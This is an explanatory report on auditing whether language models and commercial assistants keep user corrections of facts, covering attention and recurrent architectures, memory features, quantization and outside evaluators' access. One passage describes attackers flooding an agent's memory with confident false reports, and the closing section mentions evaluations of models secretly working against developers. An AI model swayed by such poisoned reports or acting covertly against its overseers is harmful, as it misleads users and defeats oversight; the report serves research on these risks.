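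In a finer measurement of models with up to 3 billion parameters, size predicted capacity, but the training recipe made no detectable difference. Only three of the 11 models had new recipes, so the comparison could easily have missed an effect. The two methods also give different results for the GPT-2 models. One gives them a capacity of three bindings, while they are too weak to measure with the other. The paper is a preprint under review. Its results fit the idea that training matters, but recipes differ in so many ways that the results cannot identify the cause.

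The number of facts in an audit conversation therefore has to suit the model. A conversation about six travellers could test how Qwen2.5-3B handles a correction, but most Pythia models might fail it even if no traveller's day changed. Testing the model on a version that gives only the current facts would reveal this.

Guo and colleagues examined individual attention heads most closely in Pythia-160M. This model got only 59% right with a single pair in Ravulapalli and Chadha's test, while the 11 others in the finer measurement got 92 to 99%. A mechanism found in such a weak model may not be the one that matters in stronger models.

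### Design features that move an intervention

Even among transformers, some design choices change what an intervention does. In many models, several attention heads share one set of key and value vectors. If a layer has 32 heads and eight sets of keys, changing one set affects four heads, whereas changing a query affects only one. An auditor who wants to test a single head has to give it a separate copy of the keys first. Otherwise, a key shift may look stronger than a query shift because it reaches more heads.

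Other models compress what they store. In multi-head latent attention, a layer stores one short vector per token and computes the keys and values for all its heads from that vector. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) names Kimi Linear as a model with this design. Changing the stored vector alters both which token the heads select and what they copy from it. To separate these effects, the auditor has to intervene after the model has computed the keys, but software built for speed may skip computing them.

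In a local attention layer, each token can attend only to a limited number of recent tokens. If the limit is 1,024 and the correction came 3,000 tokens before the question, the heads in that layer cannot attend to "Thursday" from the question. Information about the day may still reach them through tokens in between, or through another layer without this limit. An exchange that works in a short conversation can therefore fail in a long one, so the auditor has to repeat the search for the right place at the conversation lengths that matter.

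With rotary position encoding, a stored key also depends on the token's position. If an auditor copies a key from token 40 to token 60, attention heads will treat it as 20 tokens further away than it is. The auditor can avoid this error by copying the key before the model adds the position, or by writing both conversations so that the matching words have the same positions. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, matched the positions when they exchanged activations between prompts.

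In a mixture-of-experts model, each expert layer contains many MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token based on the token's activation. A copied activation can lead the router to choose different experts, which may change the answer even if the copied fact itself had no effect. Recording the router's choices and repeating the exchange with those choices held fixed would show how much the change in experts affects the answer.

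### Open models with a recurrent state

A larger difference is that some models do not keep key and value vectors in every layer. Some of their layers instead have a recurrent state, a fixed-size memory that the model rewrites at each token. Pure recurrent models such as Mamba use only recurrent layers, while hybrids combine them with ordinary attention.

Hybrids are now common among open-weight models. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* lists Jamba, Nemotron-H, MiniMax-01, Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear. *DASC* (2026), a paper on compressing recurrent states, adds Kimi K3, and other researchers have studied the hybrids Granite-4.0-H and Falcon-H1.

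| Models | Type of recurrent memory | Combination with attention |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 | Gated DeltaNet | In Qwen3.5, one attention layer after every three recurrent ones |
| Kimi Linear, Kimi K3 | Kimi Delta Attention | In Kimi Linear, attention with compressed keys |
| Granite-4.0-H | Mamba-2 | Four attention layers out of 40 in two of the models |
| Jamba, Nemotron-H | Mamba | Alternating with attention layers |
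| Falcon-H1 | Mamba | Side by side with attention in the same layer |
| MiniMax-01 | Lightning Attention | Alternating with attention layers |

An auditor cannot infer which kind of memory a model has from the name of its family. Qwen2.5, the source of much of the evidence on old-value errors, has attention in every layer, but Qwen3.5 has it in only a quarter of its layers. A method that redirects attention in Qwen2.5 would therefore not act on most of Qwen3.5's layers.

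### How a recurrent memory takes in a correction

Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention both build on the delta rule, which Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Attention Architectures*, set out alongside its variants. In its basic form, a layer updates its memory S at each token as follows:

S′ = S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ

Here k is the token's key, v is its value vector, and Sk is what the memory currently returns for that key. The layer writes the difference between v and Sk, scaled by β, a number between 0 and 1. To read from the memory, the layer multiplies S by a query.

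Suppose the memory returns the old value, "Tuesday", for a key k of length 1. "Thursday" then arrives with the same key and β = 0.8. Since kᵀk = 1,

S′k = old + 0.8 × (new − old) = 0.2 × old + 0.8 × new

The memory now returns a mixture of 20% Tuesday and 80% Thursday. With β = 1 it would return only Thursday, and with β = 0 it would still return only Tuesday.

The two statements about Maria's flight have different words around them, so their keys will probably differ. Suppose both keys have length 1 and a cosine of 0.5, and β is 1. If the memory contains only the original fact, it returns 0.5 × old for the new key k′. The layer therefore adds (new − 0.5 × old)k′ᵀ, and the two keys now return

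S′k′ = 0.5 × old + (new − 0.5 × old) = new

S′k = old + 0.5 × (new − 0.5 × old) = 0.75 × old + 0.5 × new

A question with a query like the new key would retrieve Thursday. With a query like the original key, it would retrieve more of Tuesday than of Thursday, even though the layer wrote the correction at full strength. (The weights in the last line need not add up to 1.)

The correction can also affect what the layer returns for Omar. If his key has a cosine of 0.2 with k′, the update changes what his key returns by a fifth of the difference that the layer wrote for Maria. Asking about Omar's day is therefore as useful a control in these models as in transformers, although an error would have a different cause.

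Gated DeltaNet also multiplies the whole memory by a decay factor at each token, so every fact gradually fades. Mamba-2 has this decay but does not subtract the old content. In a simplified version with a decay factor of 0.9, writing Thursday to the same key would give 0.9 × old + new, leaving the two days almost equally strong.

In the delta rule, β controls both how much the layer erases and how much it writes. Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026) separate these controls in *Gated DeltaNet-2*. This could help when a user withdraws a day, such as Tuesday, without naming another, because the layer should then erase the old day without writing a replacement. They tested general recall but did not test corrections.

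The worked cases describe a single memory with idealised keys. A real model has many such memories, and nothing guarantees that any of them stores Maria's flight under one key.

### What an auditor can change instead

Guo and colleagues replaced the keys at the old values in Qwen2.5-7B, but a recurrent layer has no equivalent of those keys. *Just Let Linear States Forget the Distant Past* (2026) points out that the recurrent state does not keep a separately addressable value for each earlier token. If the memory returns a mixture of Tuesday and Thursday, an auditor cannot tell from the state alone which part came from which sentence.

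An auditor can still intervene at other points:

- At the correction, by changing the key, the value vector or β before the layer mixes them into the state.
- Between the correction and the question, by replacing the whole state with one from another conversation.
- At the question, by replacing what the layer reads from its state.

*Just Let Linear States Forget the Distant Past* expresses the state as a sum of what each token wrote, transformed by all later updates. The auditor could therefore also record every key, β and decay factor, set the value vector at "Tuesday" to zero, and recompute the state. This would remove what that token wrote directly, but not the information from it that had already reached later tokens. Nobody appears to have tried this on corrections.

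An auditor who wants to replace a whole state has to save it right after the correction. *Tandem* (2026), a paper on running hybrids on phones, notes that the final state also contains everything after the point of interest. In Qwen3.5-4B, the recurrent state takes up 50.25 MiB, so saving it after each of 1,000 tokens would require about 49 GiB. *Beyond K/V Caches* (2026) adds that each Gated DeltaNet layer stores a short history of recent inputs, which affects what it reads and writes next. Copying only the main state would therefore leave traces of the original conversation in place.

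Some methods for recurrent models are much coarser than changing a few attention heads. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) multiplied selected parts of a layer's activations by 2 or 5, because Mamba has no explicit attention heads to steer. This improved results by 8.27% on average across seven models and six benchmarks. But in the smallest Mamba model they selected 668 of 768 parts, so the intervention could hardly show which part held a particular fact.

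An auditor who only needs to know which words influenced an answer can use *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) on both transformers and hybrids. It compares the original prompt with one in which chosen words are masked, then divides the change in the answer's log-probability among those words. In Maria's conversation, it could give "Tuesday" a negative score for making the answer "Thursday" less likely. In tests on Qwen3.5-9B, it did better than an earlier method on 9 of 13 tasks by one measure and on 12 by another. But it scores only words, so the auditor could not use it to tell whether the model lost the correction or failed to select it.

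### When Mamba overlooks the right fact

A recurrent model can fail to recall a fact because its memory is too small. *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) uses a task in which this should not matter. The prompt gives the name to look up before the phonebook, so the model has to remember only one number. Two Mamba-2 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters still became less accurate as the phonebook grew. Putting the word "target" in front of the right entry more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phonebooks.

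Each Mamba layer computes a gate, Δ, from the current token. The larger Δ is, the more strongly the layer writes the token into its memory and the more of the old content it discards. In a simplified memory with a single cell, the layer keeps a share e^(−Δ) of the old content, which is 90% at Δ = 0.1 but only 14% at Δ = 2.

Yarden and colleagues changed the gates at only the ten digits of the right phone number:

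| Intervention | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Copy the gates from the marked phonebook into the unmarked one | Rose almost to the level of the marked phonebook |
| Copy the gates from the unmarked phonebook into the marked one | Fell to the level of the unmarked phonebook |
| Multiply the gates in the unmarked phonebook by a large factor | Became nearly perfect |
| Multiply them by a factor below 1 | Fell, in the extreme almost to zero |

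The models could therefore store and retrieve the number if the gates were right. Probe results suggested that the gates were often wrong because the models identified the right entry too late. With the word "target", a probe could distinguish the right entry from the others after one or two layers. Without it, the probe needed nearly ten layers to reach its best performance, and the gates needed several more layers to reflect the difference. Copying gates helped mostly in the early and middle layers, some of which had to store the number before their gates could reflect its importance.

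By analogy, a Mamba model might handle a correction more easily when the word "Correction" comes just before Maria's new day than when the change follows from something much earlier in the text. This is speculative, because the phonebook entries never changed. The researchers also had to know which digits mattered before they could intervene. Still, an auditor of a Mamba model, which has no attention scores, can swap its gates at the words of a correction instead.

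A recurrent model may recall poorly because of its training rather than its architecture. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) reports that such models could learn to recall many associations when trained directly on the task, and that the number grew roughly in proportion to the size of the recurrent state. However, a typical recurrent model with ordinary language training did not reliably copy from its context, while a comparable model with standard attention did.

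Developers can also add exact storage to a recurrent layer. *A Hippocampus for Linear Attention* (Cui, 2026) adds a small cache that keeps the tokens whose content differed most from what the memory predicted. The cache might keep a correction, because a correction contradicts the stored fact. But it could also hold the original statement, and the two would then compete as they do in a transformer.

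### Where hybrids keep facts and requests

In a hybrid model, a correction could be in the attention layers, the recurrent layers or both. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B two contexts, each with its own small dictionary and an instruction about which language to answer in. They then combined the stored key and value vectors from one context with the recurrent state from the other, and asked for a word's entry. In at least 99% of cases, the model gave the entry from the first context in the language specified by the second context's instruction.

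The split suggests that corrections to facts and corrections to instructions may need different tests. When the researchers kept only the keys and value vectors from a context that said "answer only in French", the models could name French as the requested language but answered in English. Asking the models directly would have suggested that they had taken in the instruction, but their behaviour showed otherwise. Part of this effect may be an artefact, because emptying one of the memories creates a state that never occurs naturally. The exchange between two complete contexts is less open to that objection.

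The models could not retrieve any entries when they had only the recurrent state. They also tended to say that "sunlight" was in a list that contained "sunflower" and "moonlight". The state kept the parts of the words but not which parts belonged together, so it would probably be a poor place to look for the link between Maria and Thursday.

Zeng and colleagues got a seemingly contradictory result when they copied the recurrent state after the model had read the question. Afendulev and colleagues had copied it before. In Qwen3.5-9B, Zeng and colleagues copied the state of one block of layers from a prompt that asked about "banana" into a prompt that asked about "ginger", and the model then gave banana's entry in 99% of cases. Both findings make sense if the recurrent state carries what the question asks for, and the attention layers hold the facts and look up the answer.

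An auditor who ignores this timing could misread a result. Copying a state from a conversation that asks about Omar could make the model answer with Omar's day, even if what it has stored about Maria hasn't changed. To exchange the correction itself, the auditor should start by swapping the key and value vectors at and after the correction, and ask the same question in both conversations.

The right place to test also changes with model size. In six Qwen3.5 models, Zeng and colleagues replaced the output of recurrent blocks at the last token and, in a separate test, removed those blocks. Each block consists of the three recurrent layers between two attention layers.

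| Model | Blocks involved | Answers redirected by replacing them | Accuracy after removing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 1 | 99% | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1 | 100% | 41% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1 | 70% | 94% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1 | 98% | 92% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5 | 98% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 3 | 75% | 34% |

Removing the relevant block hardly reduces the accuracy of the 9-billion-parameter model, because later attention layers can still retrieve the entry. An auditor who only removed components would conclude that the block does not matter, even though replacing it almost always changes the answer. In the two largest models, no single block could redirect the answer, so a search through individual blocks would find nothing.

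An auditor who tests layers one at a time can miss an effect that appears when a whole block is replaced. In Qwen3.5-9B, replacing all three layers of the block redirected 99% of answers on the main version of the task, but replacing any one of them redirected none. In a small Granite model, replacing a single layer redirected 93%.

The mixture-of-experts model in the last row of the table depended on its blocks much more than the 27-billion-parameter model, which has no experts. Expert routing may be the reason, but the two models also have different numbers of layers, and Zeng and colleagues leave the comparison for future work. All of these experiments used dictionaries of eight entries that never changed, so they show where a hybrid looks up a fact but give little evidence of how it handles a correction.

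### What carries over to a new family

The audit's question, behavioural tests and controls are the same for a transformer, a Mamba model and a hybrid. Only the number of facts in a conversation may need to change.

Some of the computation may also carry over between model families. Zeng and colleagues replaced the relevant block in a small Granite model with one from a small Qwen3.5 model, adding linear maps to translate between their activations. The Granite model got 92% of answers right, compared with 1% when they removed its own block without a replacement. The two blocks do similar work even though the models use different types of recurrent memory. But the replacement worked only because the researchers knew where each block was and had fitted a translation between the models.

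The settings of an internal test have to be chosen again for each model:

| Setting | What can go wrong | How to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Site | One layer is enough in a small Granite model, but Qwen3.5-27B needs five blocks | Search single layers, whole blocks and groups of blocks |
| Direction | A query shift works in Gemma-2-9B but not in Llama-3.1-8B | Estimate directions in the model under test, for both queries and keys |
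| Threshold | A random direction changes the logit gap by 1.02 in Llama-3.1-8B, more than the query shift does | Compare each effect with random directions in the same model |

Before applying these settings to corrections, the auditor can try them on a fact that does not change. In one conversation, the user says from the start that Maria leaves on Thursday, and in another, on Saturday. If copying activations from the second into the first does not change the answer to "Saturday", the auditor has not found a suitable place to copy them, and a negative result on corrected conversations would not show whether the model uses corrections. If the copy works here but fails on corrected conversations, the failure is more informative, although the model may still process a correction in a different place from a fact it reads only once.

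## What can be tested in deployed assistants

An assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude consists of a language model and the software around it. The software assembles the text that the model reads, which may differ from what the user typed. If a correction never reaches the model, experiments on attention heads can't explain the wrong answer. Outsiders can rarely examine a commercial model's activations, so they have to infer from its answers where the correction was lost.

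### From the correction to the answer

Suppose a user tells an assistant that Maria's flight leaves on Tuesday. Many messages later, the user adds, "Actually, make that Thursday." The next day, the user opens a new conversation and asks for a taxi to take Maria to the airport. Thursday can get lost at any of these stages:

| Stage | How Thursday can get lost |
|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | The developer has told the model to trust booking records over the user's messages |
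| Summary | The software replaces old messages with a summary that mentions only Tuesday |
| Stored memory | The software saves Tuesday after the first message and does not replace it after the second |
| Retrieval | A search for "Maria's flight" finds the first message but not the second, which contains neither word |
| Compressed weights | Both days reach the model, but it was stored at a lower precision and now chooses the old day more often |
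| Reasoning | The model writes "Her flight is on Tuesday" while planning, and bases the booking on that sentence |

Some of these stages can also help. A good summary contains only the corrected day, Thursday, so the model can't confuse it with the old one. Reasoning before answering made Qwen2.5-7B more accurate on facts that changed repeatedly. A product can therefore handle corrections better or worse than the model inside it.

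### Keeping facts current in a small memory

*Supersede* (Patel, 2026) tested the memory stage separately. It used 78 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark of conversations with an assistant, each about a fact that had changed between conversations. In one condition, the model had the full text of the relevant conversations, usually about two. In the other, it read them one at a time, rewrote a set of notes of up to 300 characters after each, and answered from the notes alone.

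| Model | Correct with the full text | Correct from notes |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 82% | 63% |
| gpt-4.1 | 91% | 64% |
| gpt-5.4 | 92% | 77% |

The models could usually understand an update when they had the full text. With notes instead, gpt-5.4 lost 13 of its correct answers and gained one. The gap between full text and notes was widest in gpt-4.1, and it shrank only from 19 points in the weakest model to 15 in the strongest.

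Patel then used 25 of the questions to test whether more space for notes would help. Adding irrelevant conversations to bring the total to about 48 lowered gpt-4.1-mini's accuracy from 68% to 28%. Raising the limit on the notes to about 7,150 characters left accuracy at 28%, because the model gained four correct answers and lost four others. A sample this small could easily miss a moderate benefit.

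Patel trained Qwen2.5-3B on synthetic conversations, rewarding it for answering with the current value. On the 78 real questions, the model then gave 13 correct answers (16.7%), up from 7 (9.0%) before training. This result comes from a single training run, and Patel acknowledges that the gain may not be statistically significant.

The experiment does not show how much of the loss came from the updates, because Patel did not test the models on facts that stayed the same. Notes of 300 characters would probably lose some of those too. In most of the errors Patel describes, the fact was missing rather than out of date. For example, when asked where Rachel had moved, gpt-5.4 said it had no information about her.

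In Retinraj's tasks, gpt-6.1-sol planned almost perfectly from short running summaries, which also suggests that stronger models can overcome the problem in some settings. But those tasks stated every change explicitly, while users in LongMemEval often mention a change in passing.

### Overwriting a fact or weighing the evidence

A memory system also needs a rule for conflicting statements. The simplest is to overwrite the old value with the latest one. The system in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* instead keeps a probability for each possible value and updates it according to the evidence. This did not help on LoCoMo. On a test built around contradictory and outdated reports, the system scored 100 when it had estimates of the reports' reliability, compared with 67 for overwriting and 90 for a language model reading the raw records. The same researcher designed the system and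 the test, so the perfect score needs independent confirmation.

The basic version of the update, without reliability estimates, shows how caution can work against a genuine correction. After a report of Thursday, the system multiplies Thursday's probability by 1 − ε and the probability of each of the other n − 1 values by ε/(n − 1), then rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose ε is 0.01 and Tuesday is the only day in memory. The system adds Thursday with a weight of 0.01, which gives it a probability of about 0.0099 before the update. The products are then

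Thursday: 0.99 × 0.0099 ≈ 0.0098

Tuesday: 0.01 × 0.9901 ≈ 0.0099

Thursday ends up at 49.7%, so the memory still slightly favours Tuesday. A second report would raise Thursday to about 99%.

The system estimated a statement's reliability from its wording, which creates a different risk. It gave a confidently phrased false statement a reliability of 0.96. The paper solves this by capping the estimate at the reliability of the source. With the cap, attackers who flooded the memory with false reports never succeeded, whereas they always succeeded against simpler memories. An assistant that reads a user's email would need this kind of protection, because a stranger's confident message about Maria's flight should not outweigh the user's own correction. It would also have to track the original source of a fact when one part of the software passes it to another, which the paper describes but does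 not implement.

### What compression does to facts that change often

Developers often store weights with fewer bits to make a model cheaper to run, a method called quantization. Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati (2026), in *Compress and Forget*, compared three small open models at 16, 8 and 4 bits. Each prompt gave a person's mood, occupation, favourite colour or favourite animal several values in turn, and the model had to name the latest. For each model, the researchers focused on a number of values at which it was neither nearly perfect nor nearly always wrong:

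| Model | Values given in turn | Correct at 16 bits | Correct at 8 bits | Correct at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64 | 81.0% | 80.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 16 | 44.0% | 42.2% | 37.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 8 | 61.8% | 57.6% | 54.0% |

All three models got the same prompts at every precision. Qwen answered 40 of them correctly only at 16 bits and two only at 4 bits. The drop at 8 bits was statistically significant for Mistral and Phi but not for Qwen. At 4 bits, the share of answers that gave an old value rose from 21.5% to 24.6%.

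An overall score alone would have hidden most of this. Across all prompts, Qwen's accuracy fell by only 1.1 percentage points at 4 bits, and Phi's rose by 2.3. These scores also included questions about numbers, such as temperatures and stock prices, on which compression did not have the same harmful effect. Phi's better results on numbers probably offset its worse results on words.

Compression should rarely matter when a user corrects Maria's day once. Qwen answered at least 96% of the questions about words correctly at every precision, as long as the fact had no more than 32 values. The researchers tested only one compression tool and no large commercial models, so the size of the effect in deployed assistants is unknown. Anyone auditing an open model should still test the compressed version that people use, because it may fail a test that the original passes.

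### How users can correct a product's memory

Developers let users correct stored memories, but the old fact may remain in other places. ChatGPT can draw on saved memories, past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, users can tell the assistant that something is out of date, edit a saved memory, or enter a correction in a summary of what the product remembers. Deleting the chat that contains the old fact does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it, and deleting the memory does not delete the chat. A booking confirmation in Gmail that contains the old fact would remain after both deletions.

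The option "Don't mention this again" only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the information up. Updates to memory can also take time to reach every part of the system. The summary leaves out some details, so ChatGPT may still use Tuesday even if the summary doesn't mention it.

Claude saves memories as separate topics during a conversation. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* gives the example that if a deadline moves, Claude should know about the change in the next conversation. Users can also edit a topic themselves, and the change applies from then on. But each project has its own memory, so a correction to Maria's flight made inside a project may not reach an ordinary chat.

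Deleting a chat in Claude does not delete the memories that came from it. In an older version of the feature, which Anthropic still documents for some Enterprise customers, deleting a chat also removes its contents from memory. If a user deletes the chat about Tuesday, Claude could therefore still remember what it contained in the newer version but not in the older one.

Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains how users can edit and delete the facts they have asked Gemini to save. A label under an answer indicates that Gemini used saved facts, but Google warns that the label can be wrong. ChatGPT shows a similar list of sources, which may be incomplete, so an auditor cannot treat either as a full record of what the model read.

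These documents describe how the features should work. The closest public figures on how well they work come from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a 2026 system that rewrites memories in the background to keep them current. TechloMedia (2026) reports that OpenAI's score for staying accurate over time rose from 52.2% to 75.1%, and Patel gives 9.4% for 2024.

OpenAI's test measures whether ChatGPT accounts for the passage of time, for instance by recognising that a trip has ended. It does not measure what happens when a user corrects a fact, and OpenAI has not released the questions. None of the studies or documents discussed here estimates how often deployed assistants ignore users' corrections.

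### What three levels of access allow

How much of the proposed audit an auditor can run depends on whether they can see only the model's answers, the answers and their token probabilities, or the model's full internals.

| Access | Possible steps | What the auditor cannot determine |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Matched conversations, both kinds of question, and all controls except random heads | Whether a model that gave the old value had encoded the current one; how a correct model applied the correction |
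| Answers and token probabilities | The same, with a finer measure of how close the model came to another answer | The same |
| Full internals | All five steps | Whether the surrounding software lost the correction, unless the auditor can also see the text it assembled |

An auditor who sees only a model's answers can still collect good evidence that the model selected the correction but did not apply it. For example, the model may give Thursday as the day Maria leaves but book the cat sitter for Monday.

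An auditor can also change the text instead of the activations. If the auditor replaces "Thursday" with "Saturday" in the correction, the direct answer should become "Saturday" and the sitter's day "Friday". When both answers change in this way, the correction caused both, so it is decisive and governing, at least in the conversations tested. This test does not show which parts of the model were responsible, so it provides less basis for predicting what the model would do in a different kind of conversation.

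Token probabilities can show a weakness before it causes errors. Suppose that mentioning the old value, "Tuesday", again raises its probability from 2% to 30% and lowers that of the updated value, "Thursday", from 98% to 70%. A model that always gives its most likely answer would still say "Thursday", but the natural logarithm of the odds of "Thursday" would fall from about 3.9 to 0.8. If the assistant chooses its words at random according to their probabilities, an auditor who can't see those probabilities can still estimate the change by repeating the question, because about 30 of 100 answers would be "Tuesday" rather than about 2.

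When a model answers "Tuesday" but gives the corrected day, "Thursday", a high probability, it may have retained the correction without selecting it. It may also favour "Thursday" simply because the word appears in the conversation. Comparing the probability of "Thursday" with that of "Sunday", Omar's day, helps to distinguish these explanations but doesn't prove either. Probabilities are even less informative when the model reasons before answering. By the time it has written "Her flight is on Thursday", it has already selected the day, and the final answer is almost certain.

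### Finding the failing stage from outside

Without access to the software, an auditor can still narrow down where an assistant loses a correction by adding one stage at a time:

1. Put the original fact, the correction and the question in one short chat without stored memories. ChatGPT has an unpersonalised temporary chat for this. If the answer is wrong, the cause is probably the model or its hidden instructions.
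2. Repeat the test in a very long chat. If only this version fails, the model may have trouble with the length, or the software may have dropped or summarised the correction.
3. State and correct the fact in an ordinary chat, then ask about it in a new one. If the assistant passes the other two tests but fails here, stored memory or retrieval is the likely cause.

Each test also needs a matched version that mentions only Thursday. Guo and colleagues used this kind of comparison to diagnose the failures of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 on long logs, without access to the models' activations.

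The tests with memory take more work because earlier cases can affect later ones. In Claude, an auditor could give every case its own project, since projects do not share memories. The auditor should also wait long enough for updates to take effect. A pilot with several waiting times would show whether a failure was only a delay. The auditor should record the date and settings in case the product changes.

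When an assistant fails, the auditor can copy the conversation and, in the copy, ask the assistant to quote everything the user said about Maria's flight. If it quotes the correction, the model had access to that text when answering this request, though retrieval may not have supplied it for the original question. If it does not, the software may have lost the correction, or the model may have overlooked it.

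### The dispute over access to internals

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that evaluators who see only a model's outputs miss problems they could find with access to its weights and activations. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, makes a related argument about the risk of losing control of AI systems. It warns that governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify developers' safety claims without deeper access.

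This argument is weaker for an audit that only measures how often an assistant gets a corrected fact wrong, because matched conversations are enough for that if they resemble real use. Access to the model's internals matters more for choosing a repair. Redirecting attention to the current day cannot help if the day is missing from the activations, and changing the model will not solve the problem if the software never supplied the day. Nobody has shown that the full internal audit works for spoken corrections, so access alone would not guarantee an answer.

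According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI fear that published findings could reveal trade secrets and that outside evaluators could take information to competitors. Proposed safeguards include having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes outside assessments as a way to complement and support developers' own testing.

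A developer may have good reason to protect information that an auditor needs. To decide where to exchange a correction, the auditor has to know how the model's layers are designed, particularly in models with recurrent memory. The developer could keep the weights private and run the auditor's conversations itself, returning only the results. But unless the auditor can choose the layers, a negative result may only mean that the developer tested the wrong ones.

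### What embedded evaluators have received

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access similar to employees'. Anthropic went furthest with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute publicly.

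The most important restriction for an audit of corrections concerns model architecture. Reuters lists architecture, customer data and legally privileged information among the things METR still cannot access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting, instead says that Anthropic may ask METR to remove architectural details from its publications. If the second account is right, METR could use those details to plan an experiment but might not be able to publish enough for others to repeat it.

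Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. Those at the lowest of three levels investigate narrow questions and need permission to publish. One of them, SecureBio, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in an Anthropic risk report. Evaluators at the middle level get more information and may publish without approval, subject to redactions.

The evaluators' independence is a separate concern. Anthropic is paying Accenture, which it chose as its first embedded evaluator, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which evaluators argued against such commercial ties.

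OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Depending on the assessment, these evaluators can use model checkpoints, source code, training data and technical documentation, and talk to researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI had promised. For example, Apollo Research's team will work inside the company for four months, and it can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms that information or the team can establish it independently.

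Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, which requires different tests from those for corrected facts. Goodfire's work is closer to what an audit of corrections would need because its researchers will analyse model internals, mainly to monitor training runs and find problems in them. With the same tools and access, they might also be able to swap one correction for another and check whether the model's answers change.
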